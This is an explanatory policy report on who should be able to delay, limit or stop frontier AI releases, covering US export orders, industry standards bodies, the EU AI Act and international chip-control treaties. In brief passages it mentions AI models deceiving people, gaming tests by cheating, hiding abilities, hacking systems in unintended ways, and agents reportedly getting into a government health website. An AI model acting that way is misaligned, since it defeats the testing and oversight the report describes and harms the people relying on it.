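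Section 3(c) limits only what the order authorises, so it doesn't affect the Commerce Department's power over exports, which comes from the 2018 Act. The department used that power ten days after Trump signed the order, and a developer deciding whether to cooperate would know that it could receive a similar letter. Anthropic's actions after the controls ended also suggest that this power influences whether developers cooperate. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and computing power for joint research, and it kept coordinating with officials over who could use Mythos 5.

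No developer is known to have refused a review, so the consequences of refusing are uncertain. The Anthropic case is an imperfect guide because the company received the order despite having cooperated with testing. For the two companies reviewed in June, the process worked much like a licence, but without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

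Several of the critics would accept a real licensing power. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. De Mooy also considers review before release reasonable in principle. They object to how officials used their discretion in June.

### The accord of September 2026

In the autumn the administration emphasised companies' own controls more. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's main promises, including monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, keeping an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and bringing in outside auditors. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".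 On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the same date.

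The accord may improve what companies know about their own models, but it gives no outside body the power to delay a release. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord is voluntary.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers restricted their own models before the government did. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to selected organisations. With Fable 5, the company tried to give the public most of the benefits of such a model without the hacking abilities. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

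OpenAI also reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced and dangerous cyber functions for selected testers when it released the model in September.

A developer can restrict access more precisely than the Commerce Department did in June. It can withhold one ability and leave the rest of the model available, and it can choose users by what they do instead of by their nationality. A foreign hospital could keep using Fable 5 to summarise its records under Anthropic's own limits, but not under the government's order. Developers can also act without waiting for a law or a court.

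Developers can drop a restriction as easily as they adopt one. Hatheway objects that this leaves the public dependent on the judgement of a few executives, who may be replaced or change their minds. A model's first months are commercially valuable, so developers have a reason to keep any restricted stage short, especially when a competitor is about to release something similar. Developers may also misjudge their partners. If Semafor's report about the South Korean company is correct, Anthropic had approved a partner that US officials considered a security risk, and the officials may have had intelligence about it that Anthropic lacked.

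## Who should decide whether a model may be released in a country?

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that an outside body should test their most capable models. They disagreed about whether that body should be a federal agency or a private organization funded by the industry, and whether it should be able to stop a release. Congress had settled neither question by December, and export control was still the only federal power officials had used to take a model off the market.

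### A private regulator with a public supervisor

The plan with the most industry support came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In July 2026, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away, and called for an American standards body to test frontier models before release.

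According to TechCentral, a South African news site, AI companies would pay for the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they deceive people or act dangerously on their own.

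Under a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a US-led AI watchdog, developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The requirement would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis also wants the watchdog to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

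Hassabis's proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its new rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

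The comparison with FINRA is only partly helpful. FINRA mostly polices how brokers treat their customers, and it doesn't decide whether a share or bond is safe enough to sell. Its power over firms also comes from an act of Congress. A voluntary AI body could start work without a new law, but it would almost certainly need one before passing its test could become a condition of entering the US market.

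The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Such a body might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, since US officials had helped test that model's safeguards before its release. TechCentral expects Hassabis's plan to help mainly through a published test and an orderly way to fix flaws found later. But the Commerce Department would keep its export powers, so it could still order a company to withdraw a model that had passed the test.

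The plan also doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The United States could bar a Chinese company from selling hosted access to American customers. It would have much more trouble stopping those customers from downloading weights the company had published in Beijing.

### A federal agency that could block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a stricter system on 10 June, two days before the order against his company. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called the proposal far more aggressive than most.

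According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei wants a "qualified third party" to test every frontier model for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it, though reversal would work only for hosted models.

OpenAI published its own federal framework eight days before Amodei's essay. It also provides for an outside evaluator, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a deployment, even after a bad result.

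Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that a check just before release is the best approach. She warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that officials would face pressure to finish quickly. Unreleased models can also leak or be misused inside the company. She would instead have assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

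Quarterly assessments would cover models that the public never sees, which a release test would miss. But a company that finished a model a week after one assessment could release it nearly three months before the next, so a country that wanted to control releases would probably need both quarterly assessments and a release test.

Some members of Congress also support a power to block a model's release. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, favours an office with that power. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require testing before deployment or create ways to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

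### The companies' own Standards Authority

In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, Digital Journal, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported on 24 September that the companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

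Unlike Hassabis's plan, the Authority would have no government oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a federal supervisor. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan, the Authority would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into detailed standards, set rules for reporting incidents, and decide what qualifications outside auditors need. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. They hadn't explained what the Authority could do to a company that ignored its standards.

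The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself or leave this to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" and putting more emphasis on standards and national security. The name may change again, because an order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Since its creation, the centre has depended on agreements with developers, and it can't stop a release.

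By early December, there were no reports that the planned Authority had launched. The companies made their next joint commitments through the White House instead.

### What the White House accord requires

The agreement titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is the one Trump posted online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Its signatories promised internal monitoring, a team to check that monitoring, and outside audits. The monitoring must cover whether models hack into systems in unintended ways. An independent committee of each company's board must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

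The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to a passage quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord currently establishes no common auditor or testing method.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to apply. The companies are also due to announce by the end of December how they will introduce the technical controls, according to CNA.

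The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. They also stressed the need for standards to audit their internal controls. This overlaps with the Standards Authority's planned role, and the companies haven't explained how they would divide the work.

None of these commitments limits release, even if an auditor finds serious faults in a model. The board committee might postpone a launch until the company had fixed them, but that would be the company's own decision. The accord could still be useful, because outside auditors might find weaknesses the company missed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered.

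### Powers in Europe and Australia

In the European Union, a public body, the European Commission, can already restrict a model. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold.

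The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. The Commission can demand documents and, if these aren't enough or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

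These powers let the EU keep a hosted model out of its market even if the United States has approved it, but they can't give Europeans access to a model the United States has withheld.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would create its own regulator for frontier AI companies. The same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents quickly. The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise, and companies that broke the rules would face "significant penalties".

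The announcement didn't mention a power to block a release, and the government hadn't yet published a draft law or decided which companies the rules would cover. Independent evaluation could delay a launch only if it had to happen before release.

A company might leave a small market rather than change a model to suit one regulator. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with EU members and make access to their combined markets depend on testing before release. This would give them more influence than Australia has alone, as long as they applied the same tests and none made an exception to attract a developer.

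### How the designs compare

Several of the American answers below are provisional, because Congress hasn't passed a law and the companies haven't published a charter for the Standards Authority.

| Design | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who tests? | Who can block? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Unsettled, but independent experts would hold most board seats | AI companies | The body | Nobody at first; later, failing the test would bar a model from the US market | Developers, to a federal supervisor and the courts, if it follows FINRA |
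| Amodei's agency | Normally the president, with the Senate's approval | Normally taxpayers, for the agency itself | Qualified third parties | The government | Developers, normally to the courts |
| Standards Authority | Apparently the founding companies | Probably the founding companies | The Authority or CAISI | No power announced | No procedure announced |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own auditor | Each company | The company, with an auditor checking its controls | Only the company | No outside decision to appeal against |
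| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament choose the Commission | The EU budget | The Commission or its experts | The Commission, after release | Developers, to the EU's courts |

The easiest bodies to set up can't block a release. Three companies can found a standards body within months, but only the law can give a body the power to block a model from a competitor or an unwilling developer.

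### Capture by the industry

A regulator is "captured" when it starts serving the companies it is supposed to oversee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling, and many top-rated investments later collapsed. The Standards Authority would be especially vulnerable to capture because the companies would also choose its first chief executive. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who would choose the watchdogs.

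FINRA deals with the conflict by giving members of the public more board seats than the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this protection can weaken if the public members develop conflicts of interest. The article proposes using only non-industry money to write the standards and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. A compulsory levy would also help, because a company that dislikes a result can threaten to withhold a voluntary contribution but not a legally required one.

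Public agencies can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after many other countries had done so. An AI agency would be similarly tempted to rely on developers, since they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. For Amodei's design to work, the government would have to pay enough to hire some of these people, or find testers who don't need the companies' business.

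Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. He argues that international banking standards worked because ignoring them had real consequences. Hassabis's plan addresses this by making the test compulsory once it has been shown to work. That is sensible given how unsettled the science of testing is, but it gives companies that prefer the voluntary stage a reason to keep finding fault with the test.

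### Control by the president

A government body may be independent of the industry but too close to the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, bases this objection on the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since then. A president could dismiss an AI regulator for blocking an ally's model or approving a critic's.

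Putting a private body in front of the agency doesn't remove this problem. On Gadinis's reading, the SEC also answers to the president, and the Treasury's version of the plan would have the new body report to a Treasury official. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't use that much power without government review. An AI standards body that tried to keep a model off the market would face the same challenge, so a federal official would probably have to confirm its most important decisions.

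Gadinis would separate the writing of standards from government and have outside auditors check that companies follow them. His example is international accounting, where the profession set up a standards committee in 1973. In 2001, a new board became independent of the industry that had paid for it. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

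Accounting also shows the weakness of relying on auditors. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a body to inspect auditors. Standards and audits would also leave the decision to release with the developer unless a law required a passing result.

Supporters of an agency can reply that a president may replace its head but can't change the law it applies. If Congress listed the grounds for blocking a model and required written reasons, a court could overturn a decision made for political purposes. These rules would be a clear improvement on what happened in June, when Lutnick acted by letter and published no evidence. They would work less well where the evidence was classified, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, some test results will probably be too dangerous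 to publish.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their models, or let a body they controlled decide for them, they could face prosecution or private lawsuits, even if they did it for safety.

Joint technical standards are usually lawful, but companies can misuse them. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to the steel conduit makers' conduct. A rival might bring a similar case if the Standards Authority adopted a test that only its founders' models could easily pass.

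Government supervision can reduce this risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchange members could fix commission rates together because the SEC had the power to oversee them. The Standards Authority would have a weaker defence without a federal supervisor. Fair procedure also matters. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut off a broker's telephone connections without giving him reasons or a hearing. A private AI body would therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to offer appeals.

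The companies could lower the risk by publishing their tests, admitting competitors and letting each developer choose its own release date. But a body that let developers choose their release dates would no longer control the pace of releases. A binding limit would be safer if Congress granted an exemption or a public agency made the decision.

### Smaller developers

Large companies can afford a testing team and a month's delay more easily than small ones, and they are more likely to help write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller laboratories were already unhappy with the unpublished federal framework. Hassabis told Axios that being subject to his tests would be a "prestige kind of asset". If he is right, customers may take the frontier label as a mark of quality, and companies without it would lose business.

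Hassabis's exemption for start-ups addresses much of this objection, but it could let a small company release a dangerous model. The body could avoid this by basing the exemption on what the model can do instead of the company's size. It could also charge fees according to revenue, so a small developer with a very capable model could afford the test.

Open-weight developers would still be at a disadvantage. A company can fix a hosted model after release, so a tester might reasonably approve one despite some doubts. The tester would have to be more cautious about published weights, even if the model was no more capable. That caution would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit the companies that sell hosted access, including all three founders of the Standards Authority.

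## What would an international body do?

A government that keeps a model out of its own market can't stop another country from building a similar one or passing it on. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to limit transfers between countries, mostly by controlling AI chips. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 range from closer cooperation on export controls to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

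### Chips in exchange for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier models, check that members follow them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that didn't comply with the agency's standards. The NPT similarly makes IAEA inspection a condition of nuclear supply.

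Suppose a Gulf state wants 100,000 advanced chips for a new data centre. At present it needs permission from the US government, which may ask for commercial or diplomatic favours in return. Under Belfield's agreement, it would have to regulate frontier training at home, track its chips and let the agency monitor its compliance. If it broke the standards, suppliers would withhold further chips until it complied again.

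Chip makers and sellers would report each transfer to a registry. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. Auditors would then check a random sample of suppliers and data centres. The agency would begin with remote monitoring and move to on-site inspections later. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. To avoid similar opposition, inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

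Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of mutual hostility and fears of espionage. It would therefore have no inspectors in the country most able to compete with its members. Critics could also object that, like the NPT, the agreement would divide countries allowed to have a technology from the rest. Belfield replies that US chip controls already affect the whole world, and that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. This reply has weakened since January 2026, when the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China without asking for such inspections.

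*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a narrower plan that needs no new agency. It aims to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, tell allies about suspicious shipments, verify that owners had scrapped obsolete chips, and protect model weights from theft. AI companies would block malicious requests, much as DNA-synthesis companies refuse orders for known pathogens.

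Even rival governments have reason to cooperate on this, since none wants terrorists to have such tools. But the plan wouldn't slow transfers to ordinary customers or between major powers. To restrain those powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on each one's fear that rivals would sabotage its AI project if it threatened them.

### A ceiling on training

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its members fear that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China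 would lead the coalition of member countries, and a technical body would run inspections.

The draft limits the total number of operations used in training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption, for instance for medical technology |
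| Above 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Banned |

Under the commentary attached to the draft, the middle band requires reports but not approval, which contradicts the article itself. The ceiling is low in either version. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The former American control on exporting closed model weights applied only above 10²⁶ operations.

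To enforce the ceiling, members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a registered facility that inspectors could visit. BIS's threshold for remote access is equal to about 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long an unmonitored group of that size would take to train a model. At half their maximum speed for 8-bit operations, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so

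10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

Someone with a small hidden cluster could easily reach the reporting threshold, but reaching the ban at 10²⁴ would take 100 times as long, or two years.

Members would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. That body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the agreement of every country on the coalition's Executive Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips, but the commentary suggests the coalition could end this too.

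*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a way to stop large training runs, a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls and production quotas, a worldwide chip registry, and hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount. The paper compares this to a tax system, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold most of the money in advance, and auditors look for cheating afterwards.

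Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and on the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar is the weakest model for a pause because each member decides alone what to export, so a single large supplier could defeat the pause by continuing to sell.

### What members gain and outsiders lose

| Proposal | What it limits | Who counts | Who enforces | What members receive | What outsiders face |
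|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Large exports of advanced AI chips | A chip registry and the agency | Chip-exporting countries | New chips and a share in AI's benefits | No large chip purchases until they comply |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue actors' access to chips, weights and dangerous abilities | National governments | Governments and AI companies | Protection from terrorism, though there is no formal membership | Controls aimed only at rogue actors |
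| Scher and colleagues | Training, chips and some research | The technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Member governments | The right to make and use AI chips under inspection | No AI chips, possible sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a ceiling | A registry and auditors | Regulators, and limits built into chips | Protection from dangerous training runs | Export controls |

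Belfield's bargain depends on chips continuing to improve. A country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind, so it has a reason to stay in the agreement and can't gain much by stockpiling. Scher and colleagues would ban research into better AI chips, which would remove this pressure because a non-member's old chips would remain nearly as good as anyone else's.

This is one reason the two plans treat existing chips differently. Belfield wants to keep non-compliant countries away from the frontier, and controlling new chips may be enough for that. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. Chips already in use could be enough to exceed that level, so members would have 120 days to find and register them. The largest data centres are easy to find from their buildings and power supply, but clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be very hard to locate.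 The draft's appendix estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues say governments should treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both are physical, expensive and hard to make. Chips may even be easier to control at the source. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

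The comparison with nuclear inspections is less convincing for the end product. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but even if they accounted for every chip, they wouldn't know whether someone had copied a model's weights and sent them abroad.

Critics of an IAEA for AI raised this objection in 2023, and Belfield replies that an agency can monitor training before the weights exist. A frontier training run needs a huge data centre and a great deal of electricity, so it resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than ordinary software does. This is a good argument that inspectors would have something to inspect, but it doesn't settle what happens after the run. A country could follow every rule on training and then let a company publish the weights, which would give the model to all the countries that the agreement denied chips. Those countries would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer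 than it took to train.

Belfield would address this mostly through national law. Regulators would require better protection against theft and might eventually decide whether companies could release high-risk models. The agency could make both a condition of receiving chips, but it would then control the release of models as well as the trade in hardware.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many were public. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training to 10²³ operations, so that nobody can improve them much. No article bans publishing the weights of a new model. The ceiling on training is supposed to keep any new model too weak to be dangerous.

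Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen by about two-thirds a year because of better training methods. To keep the same capability out of reach, the coalition would have to lower its limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, it would have to monitor anyone with a single chip.

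Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, and inspectors might interview scientists and track where they work. The draft's commentary suggests this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But publishing a new method can spread it to millions of people, and a small group might find one without a large cluster. Belfield doesn't propose restricting such research, and concedes that his plans would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train frontier models on scattered chips.

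Chips also have more everyday uses than enriched uranium. The same data centre can train a new model or run an old one for hospitals and schools. Inspectors could distinguish the two partly by how fast the chips exchange data, because training needs much faster connections. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Companies have released much stronger models since then. If running a model can produce major advances in AI research, inspectors will also have to check what people use it for, which is harder and more intrusive.

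### Who would inspect the most powerful members?

The draft treaty allows inspectors to visit suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, every member of the Executive Council must agree to each visit, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to prevent this kind of obstruction in 1946 by proposing to remove the veto on punishments, but the Soviet Union refused.

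Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to watch each other with their own intelligence services. Both would receive everything the technical body learned, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If China refused an inspection, the United States would at least take the refusal as a warning. Smaller members would have much less protection. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and to leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips.

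Belfield's plan separates the agency that assesses a country from the governments that supply it. This would make it harder for a supplier to invent a safety problem to hurt a competitor. But it wouldn't force suppliers to act on an unfavorable report. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India shows that suppliers can waive a condition when powerful members want the trade.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would honour a halt. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that a treaty would ban, and that each side would continue in secret unless there were inspections and a threat of force. The draft treaty provides for both, including military strikes as a last resort. Its inspections would be intrusive at first, because chips that can securely report their own use may take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would accept this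 if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it. Whether leaders will come to share that estimate is a political question that better inspection technology can't settle.

### Where governments stand

No government is known to have proposed an international body with the power to withhold AI chips from a country or stop its training runs, but the general idea of an international AI agency has had official support. Several states and the UN Secretary-General called for an IAEA for AI in 2023, though Belfield notes that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time. France's national AI commission later recommended a world AI organisation to set binding standards. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on cooperation and wider access to AI.

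US policy has moved away from Belfield's plan. The plan built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Trump administration has since preferred agreements with individual countries.

In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for US support for international work on tools to slow automated AI development. This is much less than the draft treaty would impose. Governments could build such tools before agreeing on when to use them. Scher and colleagues recommend a similar order, with research into inspection methods first and binding limits later.

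The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks come early in the draft treaty's timetable, before the two countries exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems or test ways to inspect each other's chips. The United States acted alone when it issued its November rule on rented chips.

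## What should trigger a delay, a limit or a stop?

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models without publishing its criteria, so other developers couldn't tell whether their own models might be restricted too. A body that limits releases can avoid this by choosing in advance which conditions will trigger a review, delay, limit or stop. Most proposals use one of five kinds of trigger.

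| Trigger | What someone measures | Who can check it | When it restricts too much | When it restricts too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Mostly the developer, and cloud companies in part | A large model is harmless or out of date | A better method gives the same ability with less training |
| Capability | Results on tests | The developer, and outside testers with access | A model scores well by cheating | A model hides an ability, or nobody tests for it |
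| Elapsed time | Days since a release or the end of training | Anyone for releases, only insiders and auditors for internal use | A harmless model has to wait | The wait ends before anyone finds the danger |
| Incident | Actual harm, or a near miss | The developer, victims and investigators | A minor fault stops a useful model | Nobody reports it, or the first incident is a catastrophe |
| Estimated risk | The chance of a catastrophe, in the assessors' judgement | Other assessors, who can only offer another judgement | The assessors are too pessimistic | The assessors are too optimistic or give in to pressure |

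### Training compute

Legislators have mostly used training compute as the trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Both state laws also have a revenue test. In California, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Crossing the threshold in the EU or California brings duties such as reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't delay a release.

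Larger training runs usually produce more capable models, so compute is a reasonable first filter, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 by June 2025. The EU's presumption therefore now covers models far behind the best ones. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could also eventually be trained with less compute than the threshold.

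An earlier draft of another California bill, SB 1047, dealt with this by covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators dropped that wording. The governor then vetoed the final bill, questioning whether the cost and size of a training run were the right test, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recount in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The EU has kept more flexibility, because the European Commission can change its threshold and can also use other evidence, such as benchmark results, to decide that a model poses systemic risk.

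Regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own count of computing operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify it. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to report on it. Chips could count their own operations in a way that owners can't alter. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

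### Four ways round a compute threshold

Even an accurate count of training compute can miss a capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that improve an existing model with less training compute than a new one would need.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. It usually takes little compute, and it was unclear whether a former US reporting rule counted that compute. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and California's law expressly includes fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because general performance improves measurably at about that point. That cut-off may be too high for dangerous skills, since fine-tuning with less than 10 per cent of the original compute can greatly improve a model's performance at a narrow task such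 as mathematics.

A developer can also use an existing model to train a new one, for instance through distillation, which can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations from scratch might then take 8 × 10²⁴ and stay below the EU threshold. The EU's AI Act doesn't make clear whether the existing model's training counts if that model was itself below the threshold.

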